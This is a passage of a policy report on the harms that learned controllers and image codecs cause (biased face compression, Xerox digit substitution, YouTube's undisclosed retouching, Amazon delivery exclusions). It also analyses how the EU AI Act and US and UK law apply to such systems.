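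They also write that neural compression has not yet been rolled out, although they cite a July 2025 announcement of the first phone to run JPEG AI, a new neural standard. So far, the harm is predicted, with some support from experiments.

### Faces that come out lighter

Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Gone With the Bits*, tested whether neural codecs damage some people's faces more than others'. They examined nine models, several of which can work below 0.1 bits per pixel. The images measured 64 by 64 pixels, so at that rate a whole face takes up about 51 bytes, the length of a short sentence. The test had four steps:

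1. Take photographs that already carry labels for racial group (African, Asian, Caucasian or Indian) and for six features, including skin type, eye shape and hair type.
2. Train a classifier, a program that assigns labels, to recognise each feature.
3. Compress and rebuild a separate set of photographs, then run the classifiers on the results.
4. Work out the classifier's accuracy for each group. The bias is the gap between the highest accuracy and the lowest.

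For example, if a classifier still recognised the right skin type in 90% of rebuilt Caucasian faces but only 50% of African ones, the bias would be 40 percentage points.

As the bitrate fell, accuracy on skin type dropped sharply for African faces but stayed fairly stable for the other groups. The rebuilt African faces looked lighter, and Asian faces lost their original eye shape more often than others. Every model showed some bias, and no design was fairest overall. Diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise step by step, did worst on skin type and best on eye shape. The one model trained against a second network that tries to spot fakes showed the opposite pattern.

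PSNR and SSIM, the standard error scores, were nearly the same for every racial group. But PSNR's flaws as a target, described earlier, can also hide changes in skin colour. Suppose one face comes out 10 brightness levels lighter everywhere, while another has scattered errors of 10 levels, half lighter and half darker. Both have a mean squared error of 100 and a PSNR of 28.1 decibels, but only the first person's skin appears to have changed colour. LPIPS, which uses a neural network to imitate human judgement, showed a slight difference for African faces, much smaller than the one people could see.

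Training the codec on equal numbers of faces from each group may not remove the bias. More than 70% of the faces in CelebA, a popular training set, are white. Qiu and colleagues retrained the models on two racially balanced sets. One reduced the bias in some models at medium bitrates, while the other did not help and sometimes made it worse.

A training set can be balanced between groups and still be unbalanced within them. In a labelled set that Qiu and colleagues used as a guide, 58% of African faces had the second-darkest of six skin types and 39% had the darkest. A codec that learns the most common skin type will lighten darker faces, and this still happened when a codec was trained only on African faces. Skin colour came out much closer to the original when the training set contained only African faces with the darkest skin type. That result helped to identify the cause, but most face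 photographs have no skin-type label, so an operator could not easily build a separate codec for each type.

Part of the measured gap came from the classifier. When Qiu and colleagues blurred ordinary photographs without compressing them, the classifier assigned a different skin type to more than 30% of African faces, compared with at most 6% in other groups. So they also asked people to label a sample compressed to about 0.02 bits per pixel, or 10 bytes a face. People's ability to identify the original skin type of African faces fell by 32%, and the classifier's accuracy fell further. The lightening is therefore real, but the automated test exaggerates it, and an inspector who uses such a test should have people check some of the results.

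These results all come from a laboratory, at bitrates most people would not choose for a portrait. Qiu and colleagues suggest that inaccurate faces could delay a rescue in a war zone, but they did not measure any effect on the people in the photographs. They found the bias because they were looking for it and had labelled original images.

### A scanner that changed numbers

Deployed systems have also altered images. In July 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel scanned a construction plan on a Xerox machine. The copy labelled one room as about 22 square metres and a much larger room next to it as 14. In *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, Kriesel traces the error to how the machines compressed images. They cut each page into small patches, grouped the patches that looked alike, and stored only one from each group. If the software grouped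 a 6 with an 8 and stored the 8, the copy showed a clear 8 in place of the 6. A lossless version of the method corrects such mistakes by also storing the difference between each original patch and the one that replaces it, but Xerox seems to have left that step out.

Xerox's explanation changed several times in three weeks:

- Support staff had never heard of the problem when Kriesel reported it on 25 July.
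- On 6 August a vice president told Kriesel that the company knew characters could change under the compression setting called "normal". The 300-page manual mentioned it.
- Xerox then told the public that users would have to change two settings to see the problem, as HuffPost UK's *Xerox Machines Randomly Changing Numbers On Documents Says Researcher David Kriesel* reports.
- By 9 August Kriesel had reproduced it with the "higher" setting that Xerox recommended.
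- On 12 August Xerox confirmed an eight-year-old bug that could affect every compression setting. It released the first patches ten days later.

Hundreds of thousands of machines needed the patch. Xerox had no central list of customers, so nobody could tell how many machines received it.

The case shows how long a fault can last when its output looks right, though it is not evidence against machine learning, because the cause was hand-written compression code. Kriesel's colleagues noticed the first error because the room sizes made no sense, and another because a 65 had become an 85 in a column of prices that should have been in ascending order. They would have had no such clue on a page of unrelated numbers.

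Kriesel lists wrong invoices, unsafe bridges and incorrect doses of medicine as possible results, but gives no evidence that any of them happened. The absence of published reports of injuries is weak reassurance here, because he reports that affected companies did not want publicity. Large companies contacted him privately, some about security-critical documents.

### YouTube's retouched Shorts

Twelve years later, YouTube changed people's videos on purpose without telling them. Tubefilter (2025) reports that in June 2025 viewers noticed that faces and hair in some Shorts, the site's short videos, looked too neat to be real. The musicians Rick Beato and Rhett Shull then found similar changes in their own clips. A BBC article, partly reposted as QOSHE's *How YouTube's secret AI edits could bend reality* (2025), describes sharper creases in shirts, smoother skin and slightly warped ears. The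 changes were barely visible unless someone compared the two versions side by side.

In August YouTube confirmed that it was experimenting on some Shorts, using "traditional machine learning" to sharpen them and remove noise. A spokesperson denied that this was generative AI. The Atlantic's *YouTube's Sneaky AI 'Experiment'* (2025) calls the denial tricky because "generative AI" has no strict technical definition. It was unclear whether every viewer received the altered versions.

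Shull worried that his audience would think he was using AI to make his videos. Another creator runs footage through an old video recorder to give it a 1980s look, and YouTube's processing removed the grain. Both complaints are about a deployed system, but nobody has published a measurement of how viewers' trust changed. A learned program altered the pictures, and people at YouTube decided to use it without notice. The company's statements do not establish whether a learned rule also chose how strongly to process each clip, as a learned controller would.

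The creators could find the changes because they had the original files and knew their own faces. They also had large audiences, more than 5 million subscribers in Beato's case, so YouTube had reason to respond. On 26 August it said it was working on an opt-out, according to TechRadar's *YouTube admits it's been enhancing videos behind the scenes with machine learning*. YouTube announced AI upscaling for low-resolution videos before introducing it that October, a date confirmed by Bloomberg's *YouTube to Use AI to Sharpen Millions of Lower-Resolution Videos* (2025). In *5 new features to help creators shine on TV screens*, YouTube promises to keep the original files, label the enhanced versions and let creators opt out.

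Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on outside parties to report problems, worked fairly well here, within about three months. It would have been much slower if viewers had been the only people able to report the problem.

### Deliveries that reached some neighbourhoods late or not at all

In 2016 Bloomberg reporters compared the areas where Amazon offered same-day delivery with census data on race. Amazon's website let shoppers check only one ZIP code at a time, but the page's source code contained the whole list. The reporters copied it, worked out how the delivery areas overlapped with small census districts, and added up the residents on each side of the boundary. Knight Lab's *How a holiday shopping story led to an investigation of equal access* (2016) describes the method. The idea came during an earlier shopping story, when one of the reporters, who knew Chicago, noticed that the service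 left out the South Side.

MIT Technology Review (2016) reports that in Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live where the service was available. In Boston, it covered every neighbourhood except Roxbury, which is mostly black.

Amazon replied that race played no part and that it chose areas by the number of Prime members (customers who pay an annual or monthly fee for faster delivery), the distance to its warehouses and whether it could find delivery companies. According to GeekWire, Bloomberg had no evidence that Amazon used race. The stated criteria could still produce the pattern, because an area that starts with few members gets no same-day service, which gives its residents less reason to join. After the story appeared, Amazon promised to extend the service to Roxbury, the South Side and the Bronx.

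The analysis measured an effect on people, namely their access to a deployed service, but did not measure how long anyone waited. The public accounts point to a business decision based on data and do not identify a learned controller. The discovery took little work because one fixed list covered everyone. If software had instead worked out a delivery promise for each order, the reporters would have had to request quotes address by address.

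A later case in Washington has much better evidence of what people lost. According to the D.C. Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Amazon for Secretly Excluding Ward 7 & 8*, in June 2022 Amazon stopped using its own trucks for Prime deliveries in two ZIP codes east of the Anacostia River, 20019 and 20020, and relied on outside carriers such as UPS and the US Postal Service. About 48,000 Prime members lived there, and they kept paying the full price of $139 a year or $14.99 a month.

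| Prime packages delivered within two days | Share |
| --- | --- |
| The two ZIP codes, 2021 | More than 72% |
| ZIP code 20019, 2023 | 25% |
| ZIP code 20020, 2023 | 24% |
| The whole District, after the change | More than 74% |

A household in either area that ordered 50 packages a year would have gone from about 36 two-day deliveries to about 12. Meanwhile the District-wide average rose, so anyone who watched only that figure would have seen an improvement.

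Residents noticed the slow deliveries and complained. The Attorney General alleged that Amazon's representatives misled them by saying the delays were "never on purpose" or implying that they were one-off problems. The residents could perceive the harm but could not trace it to the decision. The lawsuit came two and a half years after the decision. The office did not say in its announcement what led it to investigate, but a resident could not have compiled its delivery figures by ZIP code.

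In December 2024, Amazon said it had changed its routes only to protect drivers, after targeted acts against people delivering its packages in the two areas. ABC News' *Lawsuit* reports that Amazon called the claims that its practices were discriminatory or deceptive "categorically false". The Attorney General did not dispute Amazon's right to protect its drivers, but alleged that it had concealed the change from customers who were paying for speed.

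On 1 October 2026 the Attorney General announced a settlement in which Amazon agreed to change its practices and pay $8.25 million in refunds and penalties, according to the announcement reprinted in *DC AG* (Prince Of Petworth, 2026). Brown (2026), in *Amazon to Pay $8.25 Million After D.C. Accused Company of Shortchanging Ward*, reports that $7.25 million of this is for customers. Split equally among 48,000 members, that would be about $151 each, slightly more than one year's fee, though the number who qualify may differ. Because the case settled, no trial tested the allegations.

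This is the clearest measured harm in these cases, but a human decision caused it, so it is not an example of a learned controller treating a district unfairly. Still, if a learned dispatcher had found the same saving by itself, residents would have had the same slow deliveries and even less chance of an explanation, because there would have been no manager's decision for investigators to find.

### Learned cooling and the neighbours

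The four questions are harder to apply to data-centre cooling. The trials described earlier measured energy and temperatures in running plants, and the one at Meta also measured water use, which fell. They do not show whether learned cooling has affected noise, outages or the local water supply anywhere. Alston and colleagues modelled real effects on water, but those effects came from the choice between air and evaporative cooling, which people make when they design a site.

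Even with a good water meter, a neighbour would have trouble telling whether a learned controller had raised a data centre's water use. Suppose the data centre adds servers that would raise its use by 30%. If the controller cuts use by 4%, the total rises by about 25%. If the controller instead adds 4%, the total rises by about 35%. The neighbour sees a large increase in both cases, mainly because the data centre expanded. To work out the controller's effect, an inspector would need daily water readings, records of the weather and computing load, and data from a period when the fallback system was running instead.

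Claims about noise and outages need the same care. Fan noise can increase because the controller runs the fans faster or because the site has more of them. An outage report that identifies a cooling failure would have to establish which control method was running at the time, and whether a guardrail had been triggered or a person had intervened.

### What incident databases can add

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about AI systems that have caused or nearly caused harm. Anyone can submit a report. Report 6134, for example, is The Atlantic's article on YouTube Shorts. A collection like this helps inspectors find similar cases and see how operators responded.

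The database depends on someone noticing a problem and connecting it with AI. The Shorts article exists because creators compared two versions of a video. If a controller slows a mobile user's connection for a few minutes each night, there may be no article to submit. An inspector who searches for a controller and finds no entry has therefore learned little about its safety. A search limited to AI may also miss faults in hand-written software, such as the Xerox bug, even when those faults show how a learned system could fail.

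Incident counts need similar caution. Counting each article about a famous case as a separate harm would inflate the total, and an operator that publishes its faults could easily look worse than one that does not disclose them.

### Little harm or little detection

There are few documented cases of learned controllers harming people. Either these controllers rarely harm anyone, or they cause harm more often but few people are able to find out.

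A lack of reported harm is stronger evidence that no harm happened when harm is more likely to become public. Suppose ten controllers had each harmed a group of people, and each case had a 50% chance of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so a lack of reports would be strong evidence that the harms had not happened. If each case had a 5% chance, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and a lack of reports would be very weak evidence.

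Severe harm is probably uncommon. Operators' own trials mostly show improvements on average, and many controllers work within safety limits. Journalists and academics also have strong incentives to publish dramatic failures. If a learned controller had repeatedly overheated data centres or left a city without rides, people would probably have heard about it, even if they learned the cause only later.

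For smaller or more local harms, the second reading is stronger. In each case above, whoever found the problem had something to compare the result with. Kriesel had the paper plan, the YouTube creators had their own files, Bloomberg had a list of ZIP codes, and the Attorney General had delivery figures for each area. The Xerox bug lasted eight years even though every wrong digit was visible on the page. A rider waiting for a car has nothing to compare the wait with, and a cloud customer cannot see where else a job might have run.

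Known cases like these six overstate how often a search finds harm, because people who look for a problem and find none seldom publish. In three of the six, nobody has established that a learned component was a cause.

The DiDi trial described earlier probably comes closest to a measured loss under a deployed learned controller. Drivers' income in the smallest markets was flat or slightly lower, though the difference may have been chance. It was found because the trial compared the learned dispatcher with the older method and reported results by market. A driver in one of those markets could not have shown the difference by complaining.

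The record of reported harm is fairly good evidence against frequent, dramatic harm, and some evidence about video, because uploaders can compare files. For cooling, job scheduling and how dispatchers treat small groups, it is little evidence either way, so an operator should not offer the lack of reported harm as proof that its controller is safe.

| Case | Deployed or laboratory? | Effect on people measured? | Cause | Who found it, and how |
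| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miscompressed images (Hofer and Böhme) | Laboratory | Only how risky the changes looked, with the original alongside | Learned codec | Academics, by searching compressed images by hand |
| Racial bias in compressed faces (Qiu and colleagues) | Laboratory | No; people labelled the images, but nobody measured harm to those pictured | Learned codec; the classifier exaggerated the gap | Academics, by comparing results with labelled originals |
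| Xerox scanners, 2013 | Deployed | No; possible dangers only | Hand-written compression | A user, from numbers that made no sense |
| YouTube Shorts, 2025 | Deployed | No; creators complained about trust and altered work | Learned image processing, which people chose to apply without notice | Viewers and creators, some of whom compared their own files |
| Amazon same-day delivery, 2016 | Deployed | Yes, access by neighbourhood; not waiting times | Human decision, using data | Journalists, from a list in a web page's code |
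| Amazon Prime in Washington, 2022 onwards | Deployed | Yes, two-day deliveries fell from over 72% to about 25% | Human decision | The Attorney General, with delivery figures by ZIP code |
| DiDi dispatch in small markets | Deployed, during a trial | Yes, income was flat or slightly lower, possibly by chance | Learned controller | A trial that alternated the old and new methods |

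## What the law requires of these controllers

The lack of reported harm would matter less if the law made operators look for harm. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, comes closest to this, but most of its duties apply only to "high-risk" AI systems. Providers, the organisations that develop these systems, must manage risks, keep technical records and logs, and make it possible for people to oversee the system. Deployers, the organisations that use them, have lighter duties. Google is both provider and deployer when it runs cooling software it built itself. Few duties apply outside the high-risk category, so most of the argument is about which systems belong in it.

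### Classifying a controller

Infrastructure has its own entry in the Act's list of high-risk uses, point 2 of Annex III. It covers AI systems "intended to be used as safety components" in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers health, safety or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, explain how the Commission reads this entry. An inspector who follows them has five questions to answer:

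1. **Is it an AI system?** The Act requires software that infers from its inputs how to produce an output. A hand-written threshold does not qualify. The scheduling formula that AlphaEvolve found for Google probably doesn't either, because Borg now only does the arithmetic. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition even leave out a satellite system that uses machine learning to predict traffic and allocate bandwidth.
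2. **Does it help to run a listed kind of infrastructure?** The digital list includes data centres, cloud computing, content delivery networks and public communications networks.
3. **Is the operator a "critical entity"?** A member state must have identified it as one under a 2022 directive on the resilience of essential services.
4. **Is the system a safety component?**
5. **Does an exemption apply?** Article 6(3) exempts narrow or preparatory tasks that pose no significant risk. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) expects this to matter little here, because software that directly protects infrastructure does more than a narrow task.

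Under the critical-entity condition, two data centres could run identical software and only one would have a high-risk system. The European Commission says a critical entity does not have to tell its software suppliers that it is one. A neighbour would probably have no way to find out either.

A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, so involving a person in its decisions does not change the classification. Google's 2016 cooling software, which only made recommendations to staff, would be classified the same way as the 2018 version, which controlled the equipment directly, if their intended purposes were the same.

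### Which systems the draft guidelines include

The hardest question is usually whether the system is a safety component. The European Commission gives examples of systems that are and are not, and its official help site, the AI Act Service Desk, repeats them.

| Infrastructure | High-risk | Not high-risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digital | Fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre | Network optimisation; prediction of network load |
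| Road traffic | Software that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights; real-time translation for transport staff | Traffic analysis that does not itself change how traffic is managed |
| Water and gas | Pressure sensor in a drinking-water system | Maintenance predictions for a gas pipeline with separate safety systems |
| Electricity | Detection of anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdown | Demand forecasts for grid optimisation; forecasts of grid imbalance |

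The draft guidelines cover software that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure and exclude systems that merely support, inform, organise or optimise. This reading would exclude most of the controllers in the inventory, since nearly all of them are designed to save energy, bandwidth, computing capacity or time.

However, not all the examples follow the rule. One of the high-risk traffic systems gives some road users priority over others, and the Commission describes better traffic flow as a key advantage, which makes the system an optimiser. The Commission still classes it as high-risk because a malfunction could cause collisions or delay ambulances. It accepts that a malfunction in software that forecasts grid imbalances could affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but it excludes that software because it considers the link to the harm indirect.

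### Purpose or consequences

The traffic example depends on what happens if the software fails, and the Act's definition of a safety component contains the same test. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a part is a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers the health and safety of persons or property. Parliament and the Council of member states kept that failure test when they amended the Act in July 2026, two months after the draft guidelines came out.

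The same regulation adds two paragraphs about optimisers. Among other things, Article 6(1a) excludes AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation. Article 6(1b) lifts this exclusion for any system whose failure or malfunction "would endanger health and safety".

The Commission's narrower reading has some support in the text. Annex III covers systems "intended to be used as" safety components, a phrase that fits poorly when the maker intended the system to save electricity. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes safety components of infrastructure as things the infrastructure can function without. That description fits a fire alarm much better than a cooling system.

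But Article 6(1b) would be almost redundant if purpose alone decided the question, since a system with a safety purpose is already a safety component. The provision matters only for systems built for some other purpose. Recitals explain a law and cannot override its articles. The law firms also differ in emphasis. McCann FitzGerald describes the infrastructure category as a narrow gateway, while SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* finds two routes in the Commission's guidance, one through purpose and one through the consequences of failure. On the second route, a system can qualify even if it seems unrelated to safety. The amended text favours the two-route reading, so an operator that relies on the word "optimisation" alone takes a legal risk.

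The law is less clear about danger to property. The definition mentions it, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. A court could decide either way about a pure optimiser that could ruin a hall full of servers without endangering anyone.

The guidelines are not binding, as the European Commission points out, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act. As of early December 2026, they still seem to be drafts. The consultation ran until 23 July, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026). The final version will have to address Article 6(1b), and an inspector should recheck any classification that depends on the draft.

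### A cooling controller

Under the draft guidelines, a controller like the one Gamble and Gao described at Google would probably not be high-risk, even if a member state had identified its operator as a critical entity, because the controller's purpose is to save energy.

To apply the failure test, the inspector assumes the controller fails on the hottest afternoon of the year and works out what would happen. Overheated servers usually shut themselves down, which interrupts a service and may damage property. People could be in danger if the heat started a fire, or if the servers ran an ambulance dispatch system with no backup elsewhere.

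At Google, the local control system checks every setting, and hand-written rules can take over. The draft guidelines take account of a backup that would prevent the harm, so a fallback that has been shown to work is a good argument for leaving the controller out of the category. The argument is weaker for a controller like the one Zhan and colleagues tested, whose published protection against heat was a penalty in the reward. An operator should have to produce test results for the fallback before relying on this argument.

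One could also argue that the category includes Google's controller, because it discards combinations of settings that would break a safety limit and so may not be "solely" an optimiser. The operator could reply that the hand-written limits provide the protection. The controller is probably outside the category based on the published facts, but its objective alone is not enough to show that.

Outside data centres, cooling can count as heating supply, which in the draft guidelines includes district heating and district cooling. A plant that sends chilled water to many buildings could therefore fall under point 2 if its operator were a critical entity. The failure test would then have to cover people in flats and clinics.

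### A congestion controller

A learned congestion control algorithm may meet the infrastructure condition if a content delivery network or communications service uses it. But the draft guidelines list network optimisation as outside the category, and the failure test usually excludes these algorithms too. If the controller takes most of a shared line, a neighbour's video call breaks up, but nobody's health is in danger.

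Emergency calls are the exception, because a mobile network's energy-saving controller that failed to wake a cell could leave people unable to call an ambulance. The danger is small if other cells or networks would carry the call. In a valley with one mast, it could be serious enough to make the controller a safety component, even though the draft guidelines would treat it as an optimiser. The operator's coverage maps should show which case applies.

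Neither reading protects the neighbour whose video call broke. The Act's infrastructure category concerns physical danger, and dividing a network unfairly is not physically dangerous, however many people it affects.

### A delivery router

Software that plans a delivery company's routes falls outside point 2. The European Commission limits the road traffic heading to road authorities and operators of intelligent transport systems, and a delivery company uses the roads without managing their traffic.

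A delivery router may fall under point 4 of Annex III, which covers employment and includes AI systems intended to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. A router probably qualifies if it gives the best routes to couriers who rarely refuse a job, but probably not if it gives each parcel to the nearest van with space. Couriers affected by a qualifying system would have rights that people affected by infrastructure under point 2 don't have, including a right to an explanation of significant decisions. A separate EU directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires human oversight of automated decisions about couriers who work through apps.

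The law protects customers much less. Slower deliveries in one district do not make the router high-risk, because Annex III's entry on essential services covers services such as credit, health insurance and emergency dispatch, not parcel delivery.

### What affected people lack even when a system is high-risk

The Act gives people affected by other high-risk systems several ways to find out about them. Three of these exclude point 2, and the July 2026 amendments left all three exclusions in place.

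| Provision | What it normally requires | Infrastructure systems under point 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services and some financial companies assess the effect on fundamental rights before use | Exempt |
| Article 49 | Providers register the system in an EU database, most of which is public | Registered at national level instead |
| Article 86 | Deployers explain the system's role in a decision that significantly affects someone | Exempt |

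The wording is in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, *Article 49* and *Article 86*. The European Union's amending regulation changed only the parts of Article 27 on templates and on overlap with data-protection assessments, and left Articles 49 and 86 unchanged.

Oddly, a provider that decides its infrastructure system is exempt under Article 6(3) must register it in the EU database under Article 49, while a high-risk system goes in a national register. The Act does not require that register to be public, and the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* about the database only refer providers to their national authorities. An optimiser that is not a safety component needs no entry in either the database or a national register. For most controllers in the inventory, the Act therefore creates no record that an outsider could search.

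The lack of a right to an explanation probably harms people less than it seems to. Article 86 applies when a deployer makes a decision that has legal effects on a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. A cooling controller that changes its settings every five minutes makes no decision about any particular resident. Even without the exclusion, a resident would first have to know that the controller existed, and would then struggle to use the right.

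An impact assessment would be more useful, since it happens before anyone complains and would require the operator to list the people its controller affects. But even if the exclusion were removed, many private operators would not have to do one. The requirement would then cover a public water company, for example, but probably not a private company's data centre.

The provider of a high-risk infrastructure system must still test it, document it and monitor it after launch. A provider that fails to do so can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, with the higher limit applying to large companies. Anyone can complain to the national authority that enforces the Act. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can obtain the provider's documents through that authority. The authority is a forum by Bovens's definition, even though the public sees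 little of its work.

### Security and cost

A public list of the AI systems that protect a country's water supply would help attackers choose targets. A detailed explanation of how a grid controller responds to unusual readings could also show someone how to trigger a shutdown. The European Commission notes that, for security reasons, infrastructure operators already restrict what they tell suppliers.

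This is a good reason to keep some information secret, but a weak one for having no EU register or impact assessment. The EU database already has a secure section for police, migration and border-control systems, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can access. Lawmakers could have registered infrastructure systems there too. An impact assessment can also stay confidential, or be published with the sensitive parts removed.

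In 2026, lawmakers used a separate argument, cost, to delay the high-risk rules and shorten some registration forms, but the point 2 exclusions date from the original Act. According to the European Union's amending regulation, the burden was heavier than expected because technical standards and national authorities were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. Without standards, a small supplier would have had to guess how to comply.

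Costs would also depend on which duty the law imposed. An operator that had to explain a cooling decision every five minutes would produce more than 100,000 explanations a year for each site, and hardly anyone would read them. One impact assessment and one register entry per controller would cost far less, and a regulator would learn more from them.

### Start dates and incident reports

The high-risk rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026 as first planned. For AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as some lifts or medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

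A controller already in service on 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The exemption covers the whole type and model, so once one unit is lawfully in service, a supplier can keep selling identical ones. An operator therefore has a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

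It is unclear what this means for a controller that keeps learning. The networks in Luo and colleagues' cooling trials were retrained every day, which changed the controller's behaviour but arguably not its design. Under a lenient reading, such a controller could become very different from its 2027 version without ever coming under the rules. An inspector should keep a dated copy of the controller and its test results to compare with later versions.

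Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents to the national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a provider usually has 15 days to report after it learns of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and two days for such a disruption. If another EU law already imposes an equivalent reporting duty, the provider has to report only the fundamental rights breaches under the AI Act.

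The reporting thresholds suit a blackout or a fire better than a proxy failure. A controller that used 4% more water for three years, or made a million phone connections slightly slower, would probably never cause a reportable incident. The duty to report under Article 73 also applies only to high-risk systems, so an operator that has classified its controller as an optimiser does not have to report even a serious accident under that article. However, the accident would be strong evidence that the classification was wrong.

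### Claiming for damage from a defective controller

People who are harmed can also sue. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, even without proof that they were careless. It expressly treats software as a product and covers companies that develop a product for their own use. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products.

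The liability directive's recitals treat a product as new from the moment continuous learning substantially changes it. A cooling controller from 2025 could therefore come under the new liability rules through its own retraining, even if the AI Act still treated its design as unchanged.

The directive also helps with evidence, which is usually the main obstacle for someone who cannot see the controller. Suppose a tenant with a heart condition goes to hospital after a learned controller lets the flat overheat. A claim could go like this:

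1. The tenant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as thermometer readings, medical records and a notice about new building software.
2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the controller's logs and temperature limits. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
3. If the manufacturer does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
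4. If the manufacturer discloses everything but the case is still excessively difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both. The tenant must first show that they are likely.
5. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

This could force an operator to disclose records that no journalist or neighbour would see. It also gives manufacturers a reason to keep good logs, because missing evidence can count against them.

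But the tenant has to suspect the controller before step 1. The directive also covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and loss of private data. A courier's lost income does not count by itself, nor does a late parcel, a blurry film or a dropped call, so most of the harms that learned controllers seem likely to cause fall outside the directive. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help people sue over harm from AI where someone was at fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

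### The United States

No U.S. federal law classifies infrastructure controllers the way the AI Act does. Regulators instead use powers that apply to a service regardless of what software runs it.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves and enforces mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage electricity grid. If a grid company's learned controller destabilised the system, the company could not use the software as a defence. The standards do not cover whether a data centre's cooling controller uses too much of its neighbours' water, which is mostly a matter for states and local permits.

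Telephone companies have long had to report major outages to the Federal Communications Commission, usually those that last at least 30 minutes and potentially affect 900,000 user-minutes, such as 30,000 people for half an hour. A controller that slowed a million connections by 5% would add no outage minutes. Broadband companies must also disclose how they manage their networks and how well those networks perform. That rule applies to the company that runs the line, so it would not cover a streaming service or file-sharing site whose congestion controller crowds out other traffic.

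Consumer law applies well to hidden controllers. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a practice that causes substantial injury if consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury and the benefits do not outweigh it. In a 1980 policy statement, the commission accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial. If a controller cost each of 10 million customers 50 cents, the total would be $5 million, and customers who did not know about the controller could hardly avoid the loss. The operator's best defence would be that the controller helps most customers, since those benefits would be weighed against the harm. The law is also harder to apply to bystanders, because it is written to protect consumers.

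Under section 6(b) of its founding act, the commission can order companies to answer detailed questions even without a complaint or suspicion of a particular violation. It could order the large delivery companies to report waiting times by neighbourhood. State and local officials also have their own consumer laws, such as the one the District of Columbia used to sue Amazon.

Montana is one of a few states that have gone further. Its Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires operators that let AI control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy. An inspector can ask for that policy, but the law does not set a standard of service for affected people.

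### The United Kingdom

Britain also relies on its existing regulators. Its telecommunications law covers more kinds of network problem than the American outage rules. Under the Communications Act 2003, as amended in 2021, network companies must identify and reduce the risk of "security compromises". The term includes anything that compromises a network's availability, performance or functionality, whether or not an attacker caused it. A learned controller could cause such a compromise by putting too many cells to sleep. The company would have to tell Ofcom if the effect on the network's operation were significant, which a small loss of speed spread over many customers might not be. Ofcom can also demand information on its own initiative.

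In 2025 the energy regulator Ofgem published guidance on the ethical use of AI. The guidance covers governance, risk assessment and staff skills, and adds no legal duties to those in companies' licences. Ofgem can still use it as a benchmark, and a company that ignored it would find it harder to argue that it had managed its controller responsibly.

Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide for itself whether a company has broken consumer law, and to fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Leaving out information that customers need can be a breach. A delivery company would be at risk if it sold a fast service in a district where its router no longer provided one, whether a manager or a learned rule had made the change.

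### Guidance on AI in industrial equipment

The most specific official advice on learned controllers is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies, including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It deals with computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and power stations.

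The agencies advise operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether the task needs it, set up governance and testing, keep people in charge, and make sure the system can fail safely. Much of this advice matches the guardrails and fallbacks that engineers already use, and an inspector could quickly turn it into a list of questions.

The advice is voluntary, although a court or regulator might use it as evidence of what a careful operator would do. It mainly covers the plant's safety and security, so an operator could follow all of it and still run a cooling controller that saves electricity by using more of the neighbours' water.

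## Setting up oversight that does not wait for complaints

Most controllers in the inventory probably fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules, and the other laws mostly apply after an outage, an injury or a complaint. A regulator could still set up what McCubbins and Schwartz called police-patrol oversight by writing duties into an operator's licence. A city could write similar duties into a data centre's planning permit, and a hospital could include them in a contract for building controls. Whoever writes the duties has to decide who answers for what, because responsibility is easily lost between a supplier, an operator and a regulator.

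### Between supplier, operator and regulator

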